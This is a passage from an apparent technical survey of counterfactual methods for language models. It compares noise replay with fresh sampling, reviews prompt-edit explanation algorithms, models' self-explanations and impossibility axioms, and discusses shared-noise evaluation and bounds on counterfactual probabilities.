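The first experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which every scene has labels for unethical behavior such as deception or killing. The agent was OLMo-1B, a small open model, and the labels served as categories. In one scene, the agent picked option 0, which led to physical harm. In the counterfactual scene, the new method raised the probabilities of the options that also led to physical harm, while replay raised the probability of the token "0".

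Pona and colleagues show only a few such scenes and give no totals, so the scenes illustrate the objection more than they test it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to replay, because when the new scene had more options than the old one, they set the noise of the extra options to zero, which is lower than about 63% of ordinary Gumbel draws. Drawing fresh noise for those options would have been the natural choice.

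The other two experiments are larger, use free text, and take the inferred-noise method of Ravfogel and colleagues as the baseline. The first repeats Ravfogel and colleagues' gender steering of GPT2-XL on 250 biographies, and the model continued each one from its first eight tokens. A small classifier trained on labeled biographies assigned the categories, which were 28 professions. The second uses GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Pona and colleagues replaced the last token of each prompt with the most probable alternative and had GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 1B continue the edited prompt. A similar classifier assigned the emotions.

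They also ran both experiments without fixed categories. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read the continuations from both contexts, proposed topics for grouping them, and assigned each continuation to a topic.

The first measure in the table is how often the most probable category after the change differed from the observed one. The second is how often the observed category became more probable than in fresh runs. The third is how often the new method's counterfactuals for the same original were more similar to one another than replay's were.

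| Texts and categories | Model | Category changed: new method / replay | Observed category more probable: new method / replay | New method's texts more alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, professions | GPT2-XL | 4% / 40% | 98% / 59% | 78% |
| Biographies, topics | GPT2-XL | 12% / 38% | 98% / 73% | 81% |
| Comments, emotions | GPT2-XL | 2% / 32% | 96% / 68% | 76% |
| Comments, emotions | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% / 37% | 97% / 67% | 72% |
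| Comments, topics | GPT2-XL | 27% / 54% | 87% / 48% | 82% |
| Comments, topics | Llama 3.2 1B | 41% / 67% | 75% / 47% | 80% |

The new method scores best in every comparison, which is unsurprising because it selects texts by category. The first two measures check that same category, apparently with the same classifier. The third measures only how similar the texts are to one another, and texts from one category tend to be similar. None of the three compares the counterfactual with the original text.

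The replay figures are more informative. Replay made the observed topic of a Reddit comment more probable in just under half of cases, about what we would expect if the noise carried no information about the topic. It did better for professions and emotions, so some of the meaning survives. Pona and colleagues don't report the change rate for fresh runs, so it is hard to say how bad a rate of 40% is.

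They also checked whether keeping the profession undoes the steering and brings back texts about men. It rarely did. The mix of male and female pronouns was similar with both methods.

### Choosing the categories

Someone has to decide which features of the text carry over, and everything else is sampled again. Pona and colleagues advise against categories that are too coarse, which lose important differences, or too fine, which are hard to interpret. They leave the balance to expert judgment, or to the second model if it finds the topics. In the Captain Maeve story, one person might keep the kind of ending and another the fate of the island, and they would get different counterfactuals from the same original.

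The choice of categories can also hide the effect someone is looking for. Ravfogel and colleagues found that gender steering turned a marketing professor into a professor of early childhood education. Pona and colleagues treat changes of profession as a side effect and suppress them by using professions as categories. This is reasonable for rewriting a biography, but it would suppress evidence of bias if the goal were to check the model for it.

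The classifiers also make mistakes. The profession classifier had an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.85, and the emotion classifier only 0.63. The 2% change rate for emotions therefore measures how often the classifier's label changed, and the emotion a reader would see may have changed more often.

One example Pona and colleagues give of replay failing has this problem. The original biography is about a reporter from New Jersey who founded a news website. In the replayed version, she earns a law degree and is now managing editor of a weekly column. The classifier labels her an attorney, so this counts as a change of profession, though most readers would probably say she still works in journalism. The new method's version is about a Ms. Williams who reports for a public broadcaster. She is also a journalist, but little else matches the original.

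A measure that compares characters needs no classifier, but it reflects meaning only loosely. McNichols and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between their character-based scores and teachers' ratings of how similar two student texts were.

Letting a second model find the topics saves the work of choosing categories, but it makes the counterfactual depend on that model too. GPT-4o-mini proposes topics separately for each case, and a different list could lead to a different answer. Change rates were also higher with topics than with fixed categories, up to 41%.

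Pona and colleagues consider the most important limitation to be the amount of compute that sampling requires. Each combination of model, dataset and type of category took about four hours on one graphics processor, even though the models were small for the time. Rare categories require more samples. If only 2% of the continuations in the new context are about dentists, it takes 50 samples on average to get one, and if the samples include none, the method can't return one.

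## Explaining an output by the smallest prompt change that alters it

Replay, fresh runs and comparison by meaning are all ways to work out what a model would or might have written if a given change had been made. But someone who asks why a model wrote something usually has no particular change in mind. They need a counterfactual explanation, which requires searching for a small prompt change that leads to a clearly different output.

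This kind of explanation is older than today's language models. In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier, a program that assigns labels, had put a document in a category. They looked for words whose removal would have changed the category. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for such explanations of automated decisions about people. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower.

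For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, the ideal explanation is the solution to

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures how far the changed input $x'$ is from the original.

### Four properties and one prompt

An explanation is valid if the changed input leads to a different outcome, and minimal if no smaller change would do so. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes an explanation as plausible if its new values resemble those in the system's training data. For a prompt, this roughly means that someone might write it. A set of explanations should also be diverse, with each one changing something different.

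An example from *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) shows how these properties can conflict. When given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", GPT-2 mostly wrote stories with a negative tone. The table lists some edits that might explain this. Only the first was tested, and the other outcomes are assumed for illustration.

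| Edited prompt | Words changed | Stories now positive on average? | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a short story about a dog | 1 | yes | none |
| Create a bad short story about a dog | 1 | no | not valid |
| Write a cheerful poem about spring | 6 | yes | not minimal |
| Create a horrible short story about a giggle | 1 | yes | not plausible |
| Create a horrible pun about a dog | 2 | yes | not minimal, but adds diversity |

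Changing "horrible" to "lovely" would also be valid and small, but we would learn little from it that we don't learn from deleting the word. The pun is a more informative second explanation because it leaves "horrible" in place, though it requires a larger edit.

"Minimal" can also mean either the smallest set of words that is enough to change the outcome or, as Goethals and colleagues use it, a set with no smaller part that would be enough. Suppose that deleting one word changes the outcome, and so does deleting two other words together, though neither is enough alone. Both explanations are minimal in Goethals and colleagues' sense, but only the one-word explanation is the smallest.

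### From labels to generated text

It is obvious when a classifier's outcome has changed, but almost any edit to a language model's prompt changes the generated text somehow, so we first have to decide which differences count. Word order also matters, whereas older methods mostly treated a document as an unordered collection of words. We can delete a word, blank it out or replace it, and each choice can lead to a different explanation. The outcome may also change when we rerun the prompt without editing it.

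Goethals and colleagues respond by adding a classifier that scores the output for one property, such as toxicity. They treat the language model and this classifier as a single system. To handle randomness, they run each prompt several times and combine the scores, for instance into an average or the share of toxic texts. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a minimal set of prompt parts whose removal moves the combined score past a chosen threshold. Their algorithm finds such sets as follows:

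1. Run the original prompt several times and score the outputs. If the score doesn't exceed the threshold, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace one part of the prompt, such as a word or a sentence, with an underscore. Run and score the new prompt in the same way, and repeat this for every part.
3. Accept each part whose removal alone brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining parts into sets and test these, starting with the smallest. Whenever a set succeeds, discard all larger sets that contain it.
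5. Stop after a fixed number of explanations or when time runs out.

In the dog example, the score was the average sentiment over 100 stories, and removing "horrible" moved it from below zero to above zero. Many stories were still negative. If the requirement had been that very negative stories almost never occur, removing "horrible" might not have been enough.

The method explains what a prompt tends to produce. The search does not use the particular output that someone wants explained, which fits Beckers's view that a fresh run gives the counterfactual. If someone asks about a sad story from a prompt that usually produces happy ones, the algorithm stops at step 1.

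The search can also take a lot of computation. With a 20-word prompt and 100 runs per version, the first two steps require generating 2,100 texts, and testing all pairs of words would require another 19,000.

### Headlines, toxic prompts and sad stories

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. They asked for up to five explanations per prompt and allowed 60 seconds for the search.

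In the first case study, the models continued news headlines into articles, and a classifier labeled each article as left, center or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, and set the threshold at 5 out of 10 runs. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", 8 of 10 articles from each model leaned right. With Llama, masking "RFK" reduced this number to 3. With OLMo, masking "Trump", "'Democrat" or "accusation" reduced it to 0, and masking "challenges" or even "to" reduced it to 1.

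The drop from 8 to 1 is too large to attribute to chance. The underscore is a more likely cause than the removal of "to", a word that is unlikely to make an article lean right. An underscore makes a headline look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise and may change a small model's output wherever it appears. This fits OLMo's results, in which the algorithm found an average of 4.77 explanations per headline, nearly all single words. A simple test would be to add an underscore without removing a word.

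Ten runs are also too few for borderline cases. If a headline leads to a right-leaning article 60% of the time, masking a word that has no effect will still produce fewer than 5 right-leaning articles in about 17% of tests. In a ten-word headline, at least one such word will probably appear to change the output. Goethals and colleagues' claim that their explanations are correct is therefore too confident for headlines near the threshold.

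For toxicity, they ran 1,000 prompts from a public collection 100 times each. Toxic output was rare, at 0.6% for OLMo, but one prompt ending in "band of merry Trump-" produced it in 27 of 100 runs with Llama and 3 with OLMo. They set the threshold at 5 in 100. The third study used long story prompts and masked whole sentences. One prompt parodied an argument about rights by making it about dog ownership, and Llama's continuations had an average negative score of 0.96 out of 1. Masking two sentences that called infringement of dog ownership and coercion against a person's dog immoral brought the score to zero.

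The researchers then tested whether the explanations were useful, using OLMo.

| Test | Comparison | Using the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles from new headlines | 38.3% for random headlines | 49.8% for headlines rich in the 20 words that explanations most often blamed |
| Right-leaning articles after rewording | 49.8% for the original headlines | 31.4% with synonyms for those words |
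| Toxic output from new prompts built around five words | 2.3% with words from toxic prompts | 3.0% with words from explanations |
| Average negative sentiment after paraphrasing sentences | 0.31 for random sentences | 0.28 for sentences in explanations |

The synonym test is the best evidence because it keeps each headline's topic the same, for example by replacing "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister". But we can't tell how much of the drop came from choosing the right words, since nobody replaced 20 other words for comparison. The result for new headlines may only show that certain topics lead to right-leaning articles. The difference in toxicity is 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so it could easily be due to chance, and the difference in sentiment is small too.

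Sometimes the search finds no prompt change that explains a model's behavior, as when the model leans to one side whatever the headline. Goethals and colleagues point out that this is informative, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model.

### Contrasting one answer with another

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, keep the original answer in the calculation. A contrastive explanation, in their sense, is an edited prompt together with the different answer it leads to. They solve

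$$\min_{x} \; f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \mathrm{LLM}(x_0), \mathrm{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt, $f$ now measures the size of the edit, and $g$ scores how the new answer compares with the old one. One scoring function estimates how likely it is that the new answer contradicts the original, using a model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Another estimates how much less helpful the new answer is. In one example, a chatbot answered a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When the question was only about conservatism, it gave the opposite answer.

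The simpler of their two algorithms splits the prompt into pieces of one or more words, masks each piece in turn and has a second model fill the gap. If no new answer scores high enough, it keeps the best edit and tries to add another. The main algorithm, CELL, limits the number of model runs and divides them between trying new edits and improving promising ones. Edited prompts are more plausible when the gaps are filled than when they are left as underscores. But the simpler algorithm never checks whether an early edit is still needed, so it may keep three edits where two would be enough. Given enough time, the method of Goethals and colleagues would have tested every pair of edits before trying three.

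Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 moral questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the new answer had to contradict the original. Edit size is the number of word changes divided by the length of the prompt.

| Words per piece | Explanation found | Average edit size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.32 |

Using pieces of two words instead of one makes success more likely but the edits larger. Pieces of three words make the edits larger still, without making success more likely. CELL found explanations in 89% to 95% of cases when an answer only had to be less helpful.

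They also compared CELL with asking Llama to edit the prompt so that the new answer would contradict the original answer. This worked for 12% to 15% of prompts, depending on the temperature, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. However, Llama had only one attempt, whereas CELL could keep trying until an edit succeeded.

Those repeated attempts are a problem when the model's answers are random. CELL generates one answer per edited prompt, and at high temperatures an answer may contradict the original by chance. The more prompts CELL tries, the more likely it is to find such an answer and attribute it to the edit. Its success rate was indeed higher at temperatures above 1 than at the lowest settings. Running the original prompt and the chosen edited prompt several more times would show whether the edit caused the contradiction.

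### Explanations that models write themselves

A search takes many runs, so an alternative is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. A model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a patient might say that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. We can test this claim about its own behavior by giving it the changed case in a new conversation.

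Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed a test in which the smallest valid change is known. They made three sets of 1,600 to 1,936 fictional cases, each covering every combination of a few features. The models had to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Once a model had judged every case, the researchers could look up the nearest one with the opposite answer and measure how much further the model's own suggestion went, as a fraction of the largest possible distance between two cases.

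They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, o3's suggestions always changed its prediction, but altered the input more than necessary, by 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it chose the largest possible house, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is valid but gives almost no information about where the model's prediction changes.

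When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made edits that were too small. For income, the average share of suggestions that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36% across the models. With o3, only about 40% of suggestions changed the prediction, although those that did overshot by 0.01 to 0.02. Across all models and datasets, the share of suggestions that matched the smallest valid change rose from 3% to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

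The trade-off persisted with other distance measures, 20 different wordings of the request and a higher temperature. Unstable predictions don't explain the trade-off. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for a Llama model, 91% of the suggestions that had failed with the original wording also failed with every rewording.

The results look much better in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers asked ten open models to judge whether a film review was positive, or whether one sentence followed from another. The models then had to edit the text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The table shows how often their edits changed the answer, averaged over three ways of asking.

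| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4.2% (1B) | 89.3% (70B) |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% (1.5B) | 87.3% (72B) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Llama 3 | 19.8% (1B) | 88.5% (70B) |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% (1.5B) | 93.6% (72B) |

Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success rate and general ability, but their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters. In the newer study, too, the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters had nearly equal success rates.

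When Mayne and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the smallest change to a house's description, it succeeded only 15% of the time. In the other study, a similar Llama model succeeded with 82% to 96% of the film reviews. The models are similar in size, so the gap is probably due to film reviews being easier to change. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a small edit that makes a review much more positive, whereas a small change to a house's floor area barely changes the estimated price. Kalyvas and colleagues also measure only how much of the text stays the same, which was between 75% and 92% in most settings with the largest models. They don't know the smallest edit that would have worked, so they can't say how much more the models changed than they needed to.

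Kalyvas and colleagues' evidence for a trade-off between smaller edits and a higher success rate is mixed. In one method, they asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. For film reviews, this raised the share of text that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model preserved from 78% to 89%, but lowered its success rate from 94% to 83%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also made smaller edits, but its success rate rose from 82% to 89%. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this method lowers the success rate, yet it had a higher success rate than the plain request in 11 of 20 settings.

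Neither study tested a model released in 2026. Almost all the tests used a temperature of zero, so these failures have nothing to do with the dispute over noise.

### Nine axioms that cannot all hold

Amgoud and Cooper ask which properties a method can guarantee for every classifier and every input. In their framework, an input is a list of features with values, and an explanation is a set of such values. They state nine axioms.

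| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input has at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs of the same class have the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the input has. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values that every input of that class has. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing exactly the named values always changes the class, whatever the new values are. |
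| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the input lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every input with the named values belongs to a different class from the original. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the named values into this input changes its class. |

They prove that no method can guarantee Success together with any of these combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
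- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Some of these conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. If an explanation contains only values the input already has, putting them into the input changes nothing, so Feasibility rules out Weak Validity.

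Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict. Suppose a shop's chatbot grants a refund only if the customer gives an order number and attaches a photo, and a customer gives only the number. The natural explanation is that a photo would have led to a refund. This satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity, but not Strong Validity, because a photo without a number isn't enough. An explanation that guarantees the refund would have to mention the number too, but that would violate Novelty because the customer had already given it. No explanation satisfies both axioms, so Success fails.

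Success appears in every incompatible combination because a method that never returns an explanation satisfies the other eight axioms. The theorem therefore describes what a method must give up to always return an explanation. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods satisfy Novelty and Weak Validity, which are compatible with Success.

Minimality, plausibility and diversity are not among the axioms, so the theorem doesn't explain the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. In their datasets, validity and minimality are compatible, because a smallest valid change exists whenever a model gives each of the two answers for at least one input, but the models failed to find that change.

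The theorem applies to classifiers that give each input a fixed answer and have a finite number of possible inputs. It also applies to generated text if we limit the edits, score one property of the output and apply a threshold to the exact probability of that property. Replaying generation with recorded noise also meets the theorem's conditions, because the output then depends only on the prompt. If we instead estimate scores from ten runs, the same prompt can fall on different sides of the threshold from one estimate to the next, so even Weak Validity holds only with some probability.

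The conflict between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity disappears if we can only keep or mask each word, because there is then just one way to change it. The words masked in any version that changes the outcome are then an explanation that satisfies all three. The conflict returns when we can replace words with other words, as in CELL. For example, deleting "horrible" makes the dog stories more positive, but replacing it with "tragic" probably wouldn't. The other six conflicts can arise even with masks.

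Amgoud and Cooper also assume that every class occurs for at least one input. A language model can violate this assumption, for instance if its output leans right for every headline. Success then fails because no prompt would have changed the outcome.

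## Whether an alternative should stay close to the original

A counterfactual explanation needs an edited prompt whose output clearly differs from the original output. Replaying the sampler's noise works against this because it tends to keep the two outputs similar. Beckers therefore interprets the method of Chatzi and colleagues as answering a narrower question about what the model might have written if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original. He calls this closeness a bias that suits only some purposes.

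### Comparing models with shared noise

The strongest argument for keeping an alternative close to the original comes from comparing models. Suppose we test two models on true-or-false questions without knowing that they are identical copies. Each is right 70% of the time. With separate noise, only one of them is right on 42% of the questions, and we need many runs to be confident that neither is better. If they share the same noise, they always give the same answer.

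Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) use a case like this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* to argue that evaluations should control for randomness in sampling. Their method, coupled generation, runs every model on the same prompt with the same random seed. This takes no extra computation, and they note that PyTorch's default sampler already works as a Gumbel-max sampler. The models must share a vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a particular token.

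To see where the saving comes from, let $R$ and $R'$ be 1 when the first and second model answer a given question correctly, and 0 otherwise. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R-R')=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(R')-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,R').$$

If the models are right with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, the average difference between them is 0.1 whether the noise is separate or shared. The two variances are 0.24 and 0.21. With separate noise the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is 0.45. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the second model is right whenever the first one is, so the covariance is 0.18 and the variance of the difference falls to 0.09. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, which explains the fivefold reduction in runs for tokens A and B.

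This calculation is for one fixed question. Over a whole test, two models that do badly on the same questions have correlated scores even with separate noise, so that part of the correlation is not a benefit of sharing noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues' formula seems to count it as one, though they measure the covariance question by question in their experiments.

Shared noise provably reduces the variance in two situations. In the first, there are only two possible answers and the sampler is counterfactually stable, meaning that the outcome can switch only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor than the original outcome's. In the second, answers are single tokens, the sampler is Gumbel-max, and the two models have sufficiently similar probabilities.

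The experiments used three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, plus three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU ten times, with a different seed each time. For the two smaller models on college computer science questions, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach an error of about 0.034 by 40%. The reduction rose to 75% for sufficiently similar models. Results were similar on school mathematics and programming problems, and with models from the Mistral and Qwen families. When two models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing noise no longer reduced the number of samples needed.

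Multiple-choice tests are a slightly artificial setting for a method that reduces the number of samples needed. As Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge, testers often use greedy decoding on these tests, and when only two answers are possible, one could read the probabilities directly. The method looks most useful for comparing successive versions of one model on tasks with longer answers.

### How shared noise can change a ranking

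Many evaluations ask a judge which of two answers is better, then rank models by how often they win. Shared noise can change the result of such an evaluation, even with unlimited samples. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two models give the better one with probabilities $p$ and $p'$, where $p' > p$. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the stronger model wins with probability $p'-p$ and the weaker model never wins. With separate noise, the weaker model wins with probability $p(1-p')$.

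Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two prompts. The table adds each model's average chance of giving the better answer.

| Model | Better answer to prompt 1 | Better answer to prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

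Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with separate noise, whereas model 1 ranks first with shared noise. They conclude that a model's apparent advantage may be an effect of randomness. But the reversal occurs because these win rates give no credit for ties, and shared noise produces more of them. If each tie counted as half a win, both methods would rank the models by their average chance of giving the better answer, with model 1 first. The rankings would agree because, when there are only two possible answers, wins minus losses is the same with either kind of noise. With more than two answers, the choice of noise could still affect the ranking.

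In the real comparison, the effect was small. The six models answered 500 questions from a collection of chatbot conversations, with ten seeds each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first, at 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, the uncompressed model came first at 0.367 and the compressed version second at 0.356. The order of the other four models didn't change.

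Compression plausibly makes a model slightly worse, so shared noise probably gave the more accurate ranking here. Separate noise is also valid, because someone who sends the same question to two chatbots gets two independent answers. The win rate with separate noise estimates how often that person would prefer a given chatbot's answer.

### When closeness gets in the way of an explanation

Beckers argues against favoring alternative outputs that are close to the original. On this view, a good explanation for a model that chooses at random is a small edit that gives a large probability of an output far from the original. A method that favors nearby outputs lowers that probability, which makes good explanations unnecessarily hard to find.

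Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.6, and it refuses in the run we want to explain. Deleting one word lowers that probability to 0.4, so a fresh run with the edited prompt accepts the request 60% of the time. With replay, a third of the refusals turn into acceptances. If we call an edit an explanation only when it makes a different answer more likely than not, the deletion counts as an explanation with fresh runs but not with replay.

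This doesn't confirm the objection, because replay doesn't hide the effect of the word here. The model would also have accepted the request in 40% of fresh runs of the unedited prompt, so the deletion adds only 20 percentage points. Replay gives the same figure, since a third of the original refusals, or 20% of all runs, become acceptances and no acceptance becomes a refusal. Replay leaves out the reversals that would have happened anyway, and a threshold of one half is too strict for the reversals that remain.

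The objection is stronger when the sampler preserves the wrong feature. In the example of the bear and the lion, replay made the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although that option now meant facing the lion. A study using replay would therefore find too few changes in the option number and too many in the agent's caution. Keeping the tokens close to the original also doesn't guarantee that the text as a whole stays close, as the new plot of the Captain Maeve story shows.

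### Better, worse and merely different

Someone who wants an alternative to stay close to the original may still doubt that counterfactual stability is the right kind of closeness. Haugh and Singal (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* that counterfactual stability needs support from knowledge of the particular subject, and that it can allow the switches it seems designed to exclude.

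In their example, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. The patient went untreated and had the "better" outcome. If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, the patient's counterfactual outcome under treatment should never be "bad". But stability allows a switch from "better" to "bad", because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged.

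The Gumbel-max sampler makes this switch about 6% of the time, which one can calculate by treating its choice as a race between exponential waiting times. Other stable samplers could make it anywhere from never to a third of the time. The stability condition treats outcomes as unordered labels, so it doesn't account for "bad" being worse than "better".

Inverse transform sampling, which gave strange answers for unordered outcomes, handles this case correctly when the outcomes are arranged along the line from bad to best. The patient's dart landed between 0.2 and 0.5. With treatment, a dart in that range still means "better" if it landed below 0.4, and "best" if it landed above. Lorberbom and colleagues note that the method also gives the lowest possible variance for a difference between scores that rise with the order of the outcomes. It would therefore suit a model that rates products from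 one to five stars, with the ratings listed in order.

Haugh and Singal apply their approach to a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for screening. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived otherwise. They calculate the lowest and highest values this probability can take in any causal model consistent with the known probabilities. For a patient who died without a diagnosis, it was always above 0.85. The range was about 10 percentage points wide without further assumptions, 5 with stability, and 1 with the assumption that better care never worsens the outcome. For a patient who died despite late treatment, the range was much wider and started near zero.

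A fresh simulation that ignored the patient's history put the chance of survival close to 1, and such an estimate could fall outside the range. Death despite treatment is evidence of an aggressive cancer, which would also have been present with screening. This is a good reason to carry information from the actual case into the counterfactual one. The same reason applies to a language model only if the sampler's noise is a comparable fact about the run. Beckers denies that it is, but stored noise seems to qualify.

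### Choosing a sampler by its results

Lorberbom and colleagues propose choosing a causal model by a measurable goal, such as the lowest variance in an estimated treatment effect. They train samplers from a flexible family that includes Gumbel-max, and every sampler in the family draws with the correct probabilities. In their tests, the learned samplers gave lower variance than the fixed alternatives, including on comparisons absent from the training data.

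The Gumbel-max sampler doesn't preserve the original outcome as often as possible. If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, two runs with shared Gumbel noise agree 77.6% of the time. A sampler designed for this pair of distributions could reach 80% by never switching away from a token whose probability rose. The best possible agreement rate is never more than twice that of Gumbel-max.

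No sampler can achieve the maximum for every pair of distributions with three or more outcomes. The sampler has to draw the original token before the change is chosen, so it must use the same draw for every possible change. A sampler trained for prompts that differ in a customer's sex may therefore be worse for prompts that differ in tone.

Choosing a sampler for its low variance makes sense when the goal is to estimate an average, because every sampler in the family gives the same average. It is less convincing for a claim about one past output, because low variance is no evidence that the sampler produced that output.

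### Three outcomes and many answers

Oberst and Sontag left open whether Gumbel-max is the only stable sampler. Haugh and Singal showed that it is not, and that different stable models give different answers, as Lorberbom and colleagues had also found.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example that Beckers also uses. Outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A change makes these probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The observed outcome was 1, which is now impossible, so we want to know which of the other two would have replaced it.

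| Outcome | Before | After | Gumbel-max | Simple semantics | Any stable sampler | Any compatible sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |

The calculation in the column for stable samplers appears in neither paper. The probability of outcome 2 doubled, rising proportionally more than any other outcome's, so a stable sampler that originally drew 2 always draws it again. These runs supply 0.3 of its new probability of 0.6. The other 0.3 must come from runs that originally gave 0 or 1. If it all comes from runs that gave 1, which make up 0.4 of the total, the counterfactual probability that such a run would give 2 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If it all comes from runs that gave 0, that probability is zero.

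Lally and colleagues write that stability alone allows any probability from 0 to 1, but they impose it only for the outcome that actually occurred. This calculation imposes it for every outcome that could have occurred, as Haugh and Singal do. That rules out a probability of 1, which would require some runs that originally gave outcome 2 to switch to outcome 0, even though outcome 2 gained more than outcome 0.

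Beckers objects that observing outcome 1 does not support the extra 0.05 that Gumbel-max gives to outcome 2. The Gumbel-max model does provide a reason for it. Outcome 1 won, so neither 0 nor 2 can have had exceptionally high noise. A less probable outcome needs high noise to win, so outcome 2, the more probable of the two, wins more often. If a company uses this sampler and stores the noise, replaying many runs that gave 1 will produce outcome 2 about 65% of the time. If the sampler is unknown, Beckers is right that the extra 0.05 comes from the choice of model.

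Lally and colleagues also find 0.65 unreasonable and add an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, an outcome that could have occurred but didn't must not become more likely than in a fresh run, and the observed outcome must not become less likely. In this example, the probability of outcome 0 can then be at most 0.4 and that of outcome 2 at most 0.6. Since these limits add up to 1, both probabilities must equal the values that the simple semantics gives, whether or not we also assume stability. This agreement doesn't hold in general, because stability and the simple semantics give different answers for tokens A and B.

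### Bounds instead of a single answer

One can also decline to choose a sampler and report the whole range. Suppose the observed outcome had probability $p$, and some outcome has probability $q$ after the change. With no assumption beyond the known probabilities, Lally and colleagues show that its counterfactual probability $P^*$ satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\right)\ \le\ P^*\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

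The lower limit comes from assuming that runs with other original outcomes supply as much of $q$ as they can, and the upper limit from assuming that runs with the observed outcome do. For an observed A, the limits are 0.5 and 1, the same range that the two ways of arranging the line produced. An earlier method had to consider every rule by which outcomes could depend on inputs, and the number of rules grows exponentially.

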